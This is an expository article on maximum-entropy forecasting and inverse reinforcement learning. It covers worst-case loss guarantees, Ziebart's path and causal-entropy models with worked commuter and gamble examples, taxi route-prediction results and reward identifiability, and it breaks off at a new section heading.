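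The protective forecast for the Brier score can rule out some faces, because its probabilities follow a straight line down to zero. If the average is 5, it gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to the faces from 3 to 6 and zero to 1 and 2. Under log loss, the forecaster would suffer an infinite loss if a face she had ruled out came up. A Brier score can never exceed 2, so an occasional surprise is tolerable. Her expected score is at most 0.7 for any die with an average of 5, but it is no longer the same for all of them. For example, a die with 20% 1s and 80% 6s gives 0.66.

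Maximising the right entropy does not always determine what to do. Grünwald and Dawid consider someone who must call the toss of a coin she knows nothing about and loses 1 if she is wrong. The entropy for this loss is highest for a fair coin, and against a fair coin every way of calling is equally good. But if she always calls heads and the coin has two tails, she will be wrong every time. Only calling heads or tails at random, with equal probability, keeps her expected loss at one half whatever the coin.

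The forecast can also differ from the worst-case distribution. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) studies classifiers under a family of losses that runs from absolute error to cross-entropy, the usual machine-learning name for log loss. Under cross-entropy, the worst-case distribution matches the classifier's probabilities, but under absolute error it gives equal weight to every class to which the classifier assigns nonzero probability.

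### Sparse choices in imitation learning

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, brought the Brier version into the field of learning from demonstrations. Like other maximum-entropy methods, theirs matches the demonstrator's feature averages. It then maximises a form of Tsallis entropy, which for a single choice is ½(1 − Σ π(a)²), or half the generalised entropy of the Brier score. The resulting policy follows a rule called sparsemax:

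π(a) = max(q(a)/α − τ, 0)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, α sets the scale, and τ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any action whose scaled value is below the threshold gets a probability of zero. With two actions and α = 1, a value gap of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and a gap of 1 or more gives the better action a probability of 1.

Lee and colleagues object that the softmax rule leaves too much probability on actions that experts never take, especially when there are many of them. Suppose one action is worth 3 more than each of a hundred poor ones. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives the best action a probability of only 17%, because the small probabilities of the poor actions add up. Their sparsemax policy with α = 1 gives it a probability of 100%. They also prove that this policy minimises the worst-case Brier score, extending Grünwald and Dawid's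 result to sequences of decisions.

In simulations of four continuous control problems, their method earned higher average returns than existing imitation methods. On a reaching task, it did best with fewer demonstrations, while a well-known method based on the softmax rule often failed to learn. High returns show that the learner performs the task well, but not how it would fare against the least favourable demonstrator that the feature averages allow.

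The worst-case argument therefore supports the softmax form only when the learner's predictions are scored by log loss. With the same demonstrations and feature averages but the Brier score instead, the argument equally supports giving the poorer actions zero probability.

### An insurance decision

Forecasts are often used to make a further decision, and the guarantee may not help with that decision. Suppose the owner of the die that averages 4.5 will lose 10 units if the next throw lands on 1, and she can insure against this for 1 unit. Going uninsured is better if the probability of a 1 is below 10%.

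The maximum-entropy forecast gives a 1 a probability of 0.0544, so the expected loss without insurance is 0.54 units. Insurance costs a fixed 1 unit, so minimizing expected loss under this forecast means not insuring. But the known average of 4.5 allows up to 30% of throws to be 1s, with the rest 6s, because the average is 1.5 below 6 and each 1 is 5 below it. With that die, going uninsured costs 3 units on average, so someone who wants protection against the worst case should buy insurance.

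The forecast still has an expected log loss of exactly 1.614 nats under the die of 1s and 6s, so the guarantee holds, but it covers log loss and not the owner's uninsured loss. According to Grünwald, a known average fixes the expected value of another quantity only if that quantity is a constant plus a multiple of the averaged one, at least over the outcomes that the constraint leaves possible. The log loss of the maximum-entropy forecast meets this condition, since it falls by 0.371 with each spot. A bill of 1 unit for every spot short of 6 would also meet it, and would average 1.5 with any permitted die. The uninsured loss does not meet it, because it is 10 for a 1 and zero for every other face, and its expected value can be anything from 0 to 3.

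Generalised entropy gives the right answer when it is based on the owner's loss. Someone who knew the proportion of 1s would choose the option with the lower expected loss, so the generalised entropy is the smaller of 1 and 10 × p(1). Its highest value among the permitted dice is 1, which it reaches whenever at least 10% of rolls are 1s. The maximum-entropy die has a value of 0.54, so it is not the worst case for this decision. If more than 10% of rolls are 1s, insuring is the single best action.

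A follower of Jaynes could reply that a die showing only 1s and 6s would be very peculiar, and that few of the possible sequences of throws look like that. This may be a good reason not to insure, but it depends on giving all sequences equal weight before the average is known, and the worst-case argument was supposed to avoid such assumptions. On the other hand, an owner who decides by the worst case alone would pay 2.9 units for the insurance, more than five times the loss expected under the maximum-entropy forecast, however implausible she found such a die.

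Grünwald and Dawid acknowledge that minimax reasoning has its own problems, and they neither recommend nor criticise it. They note that in many statistical problems it is more natural to guard against regret, the difference between what a person loses and what she would have lost if she had known the true distribution. In the insurance case, the largest regret is 1 for insuring (if the die never shows a 1) and 2 for not insuring. She can reduce the largest regret to two thirds by insuring with probability two thirds.

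Minimizing the largest regret leads to a different forecast under log loss as well. The maximum-entropy forecaster's loss is 1.614 nats against every permitted die, but it could have been only 0.377 if she had known that the die showed seven 5s for every 1. Her regret is 1.237 for that die, compared with 0.920 for a die of 4s and 5s. Even a cautious forecaster scored by log loss therefore needs a reason to minimize her largest loss rather than her largest regret.

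### Either/or knowledge and false constraints

Topsøe's requirement that the permitted distributions form a convex set excludes some ordinary kinds of knowledge. In an example of Grünwald's, adapted here to the commuter, the observer knows that she takes the motorway on either 10% or 95% of days, but he doesn't know which. Of the two figures, 10% has the higher entropy. If he forecasts 10%, his expected log loss is 0.325 nats if he is right, but 2.193 if the true figure is 95%. A forecast of 50% gives an expected loss of 0.693 in either case, which is the lowest worst-case loss he can guarantee. The worst-case argument therefore counts against maximising entropy over the permitted distributions here. Grünwald suspects that when the maximum entropy forecast differs from the one that protects against the worst case, the protective forecast is generally preferable.

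The guarantee also assumes that the constraint is true. If the die's real average is m, the maximum-entropy forecast for an average of 4.5 has an expected log loss of

3.283 − 0.371m

If the real average is higher than the reported 4.5, the loss is below 1.614 nats, so the forecast also protects someone who knows only that the average is at least 4.5. If the real average is lower, the loss rises, and below about 4.02 the forecaster would do better to ignore the reported figure and give every face the same probability. For a fair die, whose average is 3.5, her loss is 1.98 nats, while equal probabilities would give 1.79. The upper limit of 3 units in the insurance example fails too, because with a real average of 3.5 up to half the throws can be 1s, and going uninsured can then cost 5 units on average.

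## Inferring rewards from demonstrated paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to whole journeys. The possible outcomes are all the paths a driver could take from her starting point to her destination, and the constraints are the feature averages of the paths she did take. Many different distributions over paths can match these averages. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper about the same drivers, describes someone who drives 136.3 miles on interstates and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals with a distribution in which the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and drives in circles on that trip. This distribution has very low entropy, so maximising entropy rules it out and spreads the miles and bridges over many trips.

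### A probability for every path

Let ζ stand for a path and f(ζ) for the list of its feature totals, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The derivation for the loaded die carries over, with paths in place of faces and one multiplier for each feature:

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ′))

Here θ is the list of multipliers, and the sum, called the partition function, runs over all possible paths ζ′. Abbeel and Ng had assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, like θ · f(ζ). Ziebart and colleagues therefore treat the multipliers as reward weights and θ · f(ζ) as the path's total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

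The same formula also fits the rolls of a loaded die, which has no preferences. Interpreting θ as a driver's preferences therefore requires the further assumption that she chooses paths with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their reward.

### Fitting the weights

The right weights make the model's feature averages equal the demonstrator's. They are also the maximum-likelihood weights, meaning those that make the observed paths most probable. If the demonstrated paths have feature averages f̃, their average log-probability under the model is

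L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the model's own feature average. The gradient of L is therefore

f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or the observed averages minus the expected ones. At the maximum the gradient is zero and the averages match, as the constraint requires. The second derivative is minus the variance of the features under the model, so L has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck.

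Suppose an observer has records of ten of the commuter's trips, one by the town road, two by the mixed route and seven by the motorway. The three routes include 0, 5 and 10 motorway miles, so she averages 8 motorway miles per trip. The observer starts with the weight θ = 0, which gives each route a probability of one third and an expected 5 motorway miles. The gradient is 8 − 5 = 3, so θ should rise. With a step size of 0.02, it becomes 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. The exponentials for the three routes are 1, 1.350 and 1.822, and dividing each by their sum, 4.172, gives the new probabilities.

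| Weight θ | Town road | Mixed route | Motorway | Expected miles | Log-probability of the ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.00 | −10.99 |
| 0.06 (after one step) | 24.0% | 32.4% | 43.7% | 5.99 | −9.48 |
| 0.212 (at the maximum) | 8.2% | 23.6% | 68.2% | 8.00 | −8.07 |

The next gradient is 8 − 5.99 = 2.01, so the second step is smaller. The search ends at 8, 24 and 68%, the same percentages that the maximum-entropy calculation gives for an average of 8 miles. These differ from her actual 10, 20 and 70% because the calculation used only the average.

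If she had taken the motorway on all ten trips, no finite weight would fit her choices. Matching her average of 10 miles would require the other two routes to have zero probability, so θ would increase without limit. In their taxi work, Ziebart and colleagues subtract a penalty for large weights to stop a model with many features from memorising the training routes. The penalty also keeps the weights finite.

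### The two passes

The number of paths through a city grows exponentially with their length, and listing them all soon becomes impractical. But a path's features are sums over its road segments, so the gradient requires only the expected number of visits to each segment. Ziebart and colleagues compute these expected counts in two passes through the network.

Suppose the commuter can leave home by the motorway or by a lane that leads to a junction. At the junction she chooses between the town road and a 5-mile stretch of motorway, which completes the mixed route. Let θ be 0.06 again.

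The backward pass starts at work, which gets a value of 1. Each action's value is the exponential of its reward, multiplied by the value of the place it leads to. Each place's value is the sum of its actions' values. The junction gets 1 + 1.350 = 2.350. Home gets 1.822 for the motorway plus 2.350 for the lane, or 4.172, the same total as before.

Dividing an action's value by the value of the place where it starts gives the probability of choosing that action there. At home, the motorway has a probability of 1.822/4.172, or 43.7%, and the lane has 56.3%. At the junction, the town road has a probability of 1/2.350, or 42.6%, and the motorway stretch has 57.4%.

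The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at home and sends it along the roads in these proportions. The junction receives 56.3% of the journeys, the town road 24.0% and the motorway stretch 32.4%. Multiplying each segment's expected visits by its motorway miles and adding the results gives 5 × 0.324 + 10 × 0.437 = 5.99 expected motorway miles, as in the table. The computing time grows with the size of the network and the number of steps, not with the number of paths.

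The passes are exact in this example, which has no loops and no chance events, but the published 2008 algorithm is only approximate in general. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it gives wrong visit counts in some problems with random transitions, and Ziebart confirmed to them that it is an approximation. Their exact algorithm tracks how many steps remain, because the right action probabilities can change as a journey nears its end. On a small grid with random slips, it scored 55 on a measure of the value lost by acting on the learned reward, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm.

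### Label bias

Earlier probabilistic methods applied the softmax rule separately at each decision. They gave each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the best total reward available after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three equally good paths from A to B. Their path model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives one path 50% and the other two 25% each.

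The action-by-action model produces the same figures for the commuter's network if all three routes are equally good. At home she has two equally good actions, so the model sends half her trips down the motorway and half down the lane. At the junction it splits the lane trips equally between the other two routes. On the way back from work, where the three roads separate at once, it gives each route a third. The predictions differ because the roads divide in different places, even though her preferences are the same. Researchers call this label bias, a term from the study of models that label the items in a sequence.

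Label bias can even make the worst option the most probable. Suppose the town road and the mixed route each have a reward 0.5 higher than the motorway's. The action-by-action model gives them 31% each and the motorway 38%, while the path model gives them 38% each and the motorway 23%. However, the path model also gives every slight variant of a route its own share of the probability.

The action-by-action model is also harder to fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that its likelihood can have several peaks, so a search may stop at weights that are only locally best. None of this shows that drivers choose whole routes in advance instead of deciding at each junction, which would have to be tested with data.

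### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

To test the model, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. The researchers matched the records to the network of more than 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 for testing.

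They described each route with 22 features, consisting of the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, plus counts of five kinds of turn. They learned one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. During training, they compared the observed routes with a fixed set of reasonably good ones instead of every possible path, which saved time and limited the number of loops.

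Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points. The simplest comparison model chose the fastest route based on road speeds. Maximum margin planning, a non-probabilistic method, looks for weights under which the demonstrated routes score clearly better than the alternatives. The researchers used the action-by-action model in two ways, taking either its most probable route or the route with the lowest cost under its learned weights.

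| Model | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average distance matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy over paths | 52.98% | 78.79% | −6.85 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 50.75% | 77.74% | – |
| Action by action, most probable route | 50.37% | 77.30% | −7.91 |
| Maximum margin | 46.56% | 75.29% | – |
| Fastest route | 43.12% | 72.38% | – |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level, but they are small. The path model beat the better action-based variant by 2.23 percentage points, or about 165 of the 7,403 trips, and beat choosing the fastest route by just under 10 points. All the models failed to match nearly half the trips or more. The difference in log-probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the path model gave a typical route about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-by-action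 model, which matters more to someone who wants a forecast of probabilities than to someone who wants one best guess.

Better data helped more than the choice of model had. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added features for the time of day, accidents, congestion and closures, and a separate feature for each road segment. The path model then matched 61.0% of test trips, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route. Because they made these changes together, the route results do not show how much each one contributed. They did test the effect of the contextual features on predicting the next turn, where the model was right 91.0% of the time without them and 93.2% with them. The best rival, which used only the roads just travelled, was right 86.2% of the time.

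Snoswell and colleagues later tested the original 2008 algorithm and their own exact algorithm on GPS records of taxis in Porto, with 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than a rule of always taking the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm's share of distance matched was roughly a tenth of that rule's. Both algorithms fit the same path model, so the result is evidence against the 2008 approximation more than against the model. It also doesn't directly contradict the Pittsburgh figures, because Ziebart and colleagues had trained on a restricted set of sensible routes.

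Both studies measured how well the models predict routes. They could not test whether the learned weights matched what the drivers wanted, because nobody knows a taxi driver's true reward function.

### What matching guarantees

Because the fitted model matches the demonstrator's feature averages, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to it. If her true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, the model's expected reward equals hers, even if θ differs greatly from her true weights. The guarantee requires the model to match her true averages, but a sample of trips provides only estimates of them.

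The learner is guaranteed to earn exactly the same average reward as the demonstrator, even if it infers the wrong reward. Suppose the commuter actually dislikes motorways, with a reward of −1 for every motorway mile, but follows the motorway signs out of habit on seven trips in ten. She would score 0 if she always took the town road, but she averages −8, and so does the fitted model. The fitted weight on motorway miles is still +0.212, which has the wrong sign, because the calculation uses only her average mileage.

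The guarantee also doesn't cover a learner that uses the inferred reward in some other way. A navigation device that always recommends the route with the highest inferred reward would send her down the motorway every day, for an average of −10. Ziebart and colleagues propose using their method to recommend routes, but a device that recommends only the highest-reward route no longer matches the drivers' feature averages.

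### Sampling instead of summing

The two passes require a map of all the states and a known result for every action. A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, so the sum over paths becomes an integral that nobody can calculate exactly. Its designers may also lack an accurate model of what happens when the arm touches something. Features are also hard to pick by hand when the input is a camera image. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Training still compares observed and expected visits, and the difference determines where the network should raise or lower the reward. But without a fixed list of features to match, the guarantee no longer applies in its simple form.

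*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoids computing the full sum by estimating Z from a sample of paths. For each sampled path, it takes the exponential of the reward and divides by the probability of sampling that path. The average of these values estimates Z. In the commuter's case with θ = 0.06, sampling each route once from a uniform sampler gives values of 3.00, 4.05 and 5.47, which average 4.17, the correct value of Z.

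A poor sampler makes the estimate erratic. If it picks the town road 98% of the time and the other two routes 1% each, almost every contribution is 1.02, but a few are 135 or 182. The average is right in the long run but may be far off after a hundred samples. The ideal sampler picks each route with the probability the path model gives it, because every contribution then equals 4.17. But those probabilities depend on the reward, which the learner is still trying to find.

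Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the reward in turn. They run the current policy on the robot, use the paths to update the reward, and then adjust the policy towards paths that score well while keeping its entropy high. This brings the sampler closer to the ideal one and trains the robot to do the task. In one experiment, a robot learned to place a dish gently in a plate rack. The researchers had to add the demonstrations to small batches of sampled paths. Otherwise, the estimate of Z did not include the demonstrated paths, and the learner could raise their reward without limit.

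This procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) makes the link precise. The sampler produces the imitations, and the learned reward distinguishes them from the demonstrations. If training fully succeeds, the sampled paths have the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Such methods changed how researchers compute the reward, but kept the assumption that a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

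According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning by then was a version based on causal entropy, designed for settings where actions have random outcomes. Work from 2025 on zero-shot imitation still assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy. The original path model also remains in use for small problems. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 20 unlabelled paths across a 6-by-6 grid. Half the paths came from a simulated traveller who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks, and neither could enter water.

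Their method sorts the paths into groups, fits weights to each group with the observed-minus-expected gradient, and infers which squares are forbidden. It identified the water but also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither traveller had happened to visit. Shah and colleagues generated the paths from maximum-entropy policies, so the experiment tests the method on demonstrators who behave as its model assumes.

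## Inferring rewards when outcomes are random

The path model assumes that the demonstrator chooses a whole path. This holds if each action has only one possible result, because the actions then determine the path. But when results are random, the demonstrator chooses only the actions, and chance helps determine the path. The path model still treats lucky outcomes as if the demonstrator had chosen them.

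### A gamble

Suppose a person can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble's average reward is zero. To allow for chance, the path model multiplies the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the chance events along that path.

| Path | Chance | exp(reward) | Product | Probability in the path model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
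| Safe action | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 21.3% |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 20.086 | 10.043 | 78.5% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.2% |

The model assigns the gamble a probability of about 79%. It also predicts 403 wins for every loss, although the coin is fair. Gleave and Toyer explain that multiplying by a probability is the same as adding its logarithm to the reward. The model therefore treats the person as able to guarantee a win by giving up log 2, or 0.693, of reward. The win is then worth 2.31, still more than the safe payment of 1. The size of the loss hardly matters, and the gamble's probability would still be about 79% if losing had a reward of −100.

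Someone who gambled 79% of the time would earn 0.21 on average. The path model predicts 2.56, although no policy can average more than 1. Matching feature averages therefore loses its guarantee, because the model's distribution over paths can match the demonstrator's averages even when the policy taken from it does not. Calculating exactly doesn't help, because the fault is in the model. Gleave and Toyer point out that Guided Cost Learning, the sampling method from the previous section, has the same basis and is well founded only when actions have deterministic results.

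### Causal entropy

The entropy of a path has two parts, one from the person's choices and one from chance. Maximising the total would favour actions with random results even if the model used the true odds. If all the payoffs in the example were zero, path entropy would be highest when the person gambled two thirds of the time, because the gamble has two outcomes and the safe action has one.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed maximising only the part that comes from the choices. They called it causal entropy:

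H(A‖S) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

The probability of each action depends only on earlier actions and the states the person has observed so far. An observer who conditioned on the full list of states would be using the result of the coin toss to predict the decision to gamble. In *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013) describe the general problem as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Here the person's policy is unknown and the odds are known.

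### The soft Bellman equation

The task is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature averages. As before, each average gets a multiplier, and θ is the list of multipliers. For a given θ, the policy must maximise

E[Σ γᵗ (θ · f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

which is expected reward plus causal entropy, both discounted by γ. In a Markov decision process the policy needs only the current state (and the time, if the task has a fixed end), so the problem can be solved backwards from the last decision.

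Let Q(s, a) be the reward θ · f(s, a) for the last action. In state s, the probabilities should maximise Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)] and add up to 1. The calculation that produced the exponential form for a single distribution works here too, with Q(s, a) in place of λ f(x), and gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

With these probabilities, Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action. V(s) is therefore the most reward plus entropy that the person can get from state s. One step earlier, an action brings its own reward and then a random next state s′ worth V(s′):

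Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The same maximisation then applies at that step and at each earlier step, back to the start. The equations for V and Q together form the soft Bellman equation. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the action values, a smooth approximation to the maximum used in ordinary dynamic programming. For action values of 0 and 1 it is 1.313, and for 0 and 10 it is 10.00005. Economists reached the same equation from a theory of hidden preferences, which the next section describes.

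No decision follows the first one in this example, so each action's value is its average payment, which is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble. The model now chooses the safe action with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. If losing the gamble cost 100, its value would be −48.5 and the model would almost never choose it.

The two models value uncertain results differently. Without discounting, the causal model uses the average Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), whereas the path model uses log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp V(s′). The second expression is larger whenever the possible next states differ in value, and otherwise the two are equal. The path model therefore overrates uncertain actions. Suppose each minute of the commuter's journey reduces her reward by 0.1. Her motorway trip takes 26 minutes on average, but the path model values it the same as a trip that always takes 22 minutes. It predicts that she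 takes the motorway 50% of the time, compared with 40% in the causal model, and that she meets a jam on 1.2% of those trips instead of 20%.

This error also distorts the inferred reward. For example, a person who puts a weight of 1 on money and takes the safe action 73% of the time earns 0.73 on average. The path model matches that average with a weight of only 0.05, which suggests that she barely cares about money. Whatever the weight, the model gives the safe action a probability of at most about 51%.

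Fitting the causal model uses the same gradient and the same two passes as before, except that the backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation. If every action has only one possible result, the causal and path models are equivalent.

Ziebart and colleagues derive this form assuming that every action has positive probability and that some policy can achieve the required averages. A small sample can violate the second condition. If someone gambles ten times and wins every time, her observed average is 3, which no policy can match. The observer can avoid the problem by recording only her choices and calculating the averages from the known odds.

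### Predicting actions in sequence

Causal entropy also extends the worst-case guarantee for log loss from single forecasts to sequences. A forecaster predicts each action just before it happens, and nature chooses any policy with the known feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the forecaster's worst expected total log loss. The theorem requires that

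- the forecaster knows the dynamics, meaning the odds of each next state,
- the feature averages are correct,
- each prediction uses only what has already happened.

The reason is again that the forecaster's expected loss is the same under every permitted policy. Without discounting, her loss on an action is

−log π(a|s) = V(s) − θ · f(s, a) − Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

In the sum of expected losses, the average value of each next state cancels against the V(s) of the following step. This leaves only V at the start minus θ times the feature averages, which are the same for every permitted policy.

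The cancellation works only if the observer has the right odds. Suppose he sees average winnings of 0.73 and thinks the coin is fair, so he forecasts the safe action with a probability of 73%. If the coin actually wins 60% of the time, the gamble is worth 0.6, and average winnings of 0.73 mean the person takes the safe action only 33% of the time. The observer's expected loss is then 0.99 nats instead of 0.58, which is worse than the 0.69 he would get by giving each action 50%.

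### Simulated helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five trajectories of 100 time steps each. They learned two cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) from these imperfect demonstrations, one with causal entropy and the other with maximum margin planning, the non-probabilistic method from the taxi comparison. They then computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function and measured its performance under the true cost function.

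The maximum-margin controller performed poorly. The maximum-margin method looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and no cost function made these noisy flights optimal. The controller based on causal entropy did better than the demonstrations.

For this kind of problem, Ziebart and colleagues can guarantee that the learned controller is at least as good as the demonstrator. The simulated helicopter has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so the fitted policy is an optimal controller plus random noise. The policy matches the demonstrator's true average cost, and removing the noise can only lower that cost. The guarantee does not carry over to other tasks. For example, the commuter who disliked motorways but followed the signs out of habit would have been worse off with a device that maximised her inferred reward.

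Ziebart and colleagues used a pursuit game to compare the causal model directly with a path model that averaged over future states. Three simulated agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. Their moves succeeded with probabilities between 20% and 100%. In each of six versions of the game, the researchers trained the models on five sequences of 40 steps and predicted the agents' actions in a further sequence. The causal model consistently predicted better. Each agent played an optimal policy for a randomly chosen planning horizon rather than following the softmax rule, so the causal model's advantage did not depend on demonstrators who fit it exactly.

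In another simulation, a mechanic who could not see all of a car's faults chose which parts to test or replace. The causal model predicted the mechanic's choices better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. However, the mechanic was simulated, and the causal model had the exact failure probabilities.

### What behaviour reveals about the reward

Even if the causal model describes the demonstrator perfectly, her policy does not determine her reward. An observer can add a bonus for being in a state and subtract the expected bonus in the next state without changing the policy (see the first section). Researchers call this potential shaping.

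In the gamble, the money is one reward that fits the person's choices. Another is the logarithm of her choice probabilities, which gives −0.313 for choosing the safe action, −1.313 for choosing the gamble and nothing for the outcome. Under this second reward, she dislikes gambling and does not care whether she wins. With a fair coin, both rewards predict that she chooses the safe action 73% of the time. If the coin wins 90% of the time, the money reward predicts the safe action only 20% of the time, while the second reward still predicts it 73% of the time.

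The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the rewards in such a family give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. With the fair coin, always taking the safe action is worth 1 more than always gambling under both rewards. But an observer needs to know more about the reward to predict behaviour under new odds or to interpret what the person wants.

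Watching the person in a second environment supplies some of that information. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation for environment i gives

r(s, a) = log πᵢ(a|s) + Vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Pᵢ(s′|s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

The observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor in each environment, but not r or Vᵢ. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's removes r and leaves one linear equation for each pair of state and action, with two unknown values for each state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities can be enough.

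Changing the discount factor helps because it alters how much the future counts. Someone with a discount factor of zero would reveal the difference in immediate reward between any two actions. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 result that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factors.

What the observer can learn depends on how the two environments differ. If the person moves from the fair coin to the 90% coin, her chance of winning rises by 0.4 and her log-odds of gambling rise by 2.4, so the observer can conclude that a win is worth 6 more than a loss. But the observer still can't tell whether she dislikes gambling itself or values both outcomes less by the same amount, because either would lower her log-odds equally with both coins.

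### Assumptions in place of more environments

An observer with only one environment can narrow down the possible rewards by restricting what the reward can depend on. Gleave and Toyer show that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, the results of actions are not random, and the dynamics are what they call decomposable. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Dynamics are decomposable if chains of these links connect all the states.

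A chessboard on which every move goes to an adjacent square fails this condition. The agent has to alternate between black and white squares, so a bonus for white squares would not affect its moves. If it could also stay in place, it would spend more time on white squares, which would reveal the bonus. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard test problems in reinforcement learning satisfy the condition.

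Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains one network to tell demonstrations from imitations, uses this result to separate the reward from potential shaping. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs after training. An ant that had learned by imitation could no longer move properly, but one retrained with the separated reward developed a new crawling gait.

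Economists usually restrict the reward by assuming they know the payoff of one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. The 2025 paper on classification and regressions generalises this to a known average reward across the actions in each state. The researcher first estimates the demonstrator's policy, which is a classification problem, and then solves a linear equation by regression to find the only reward that fits both the policy and the assumption. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward based on a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new environment.

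### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations in several environments provide evidence, whereas a restriction is only an assumption, but they take a lot of work to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which it next observes the expert. The method measures how strongly the soft-optimal policy in each environment responds to small changes in the reward weights. If a change doesn't affect the policy in an environment, no number of demonstrations there can reveal it. The learner first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information.

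Villin and colleagues prove that after the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments has an upper limit roughly inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, some error may remain because parts of the reward could not be inferred from any of the available ones.

The experiments used random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. In the evenly diverse sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair of environments, while in the unevenly diverse sets, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the largest loss in true value, multiplied by 100.

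| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment once or more, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, so learning a reward does not by itself make behaviour transfer. Active choice helped most when the environments were unevenly diverse. Skipping the first phase gave the best results, although the proof requires that phase. The simulated experts followed the soft-optimal policy exactly and the learner was given their temperature, so these results show what is possible when the model of the expert is correct.

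In a further test with sets of 100 mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed the learner that no square within reach was better than any other.

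## The softmax rule as a model of human choice

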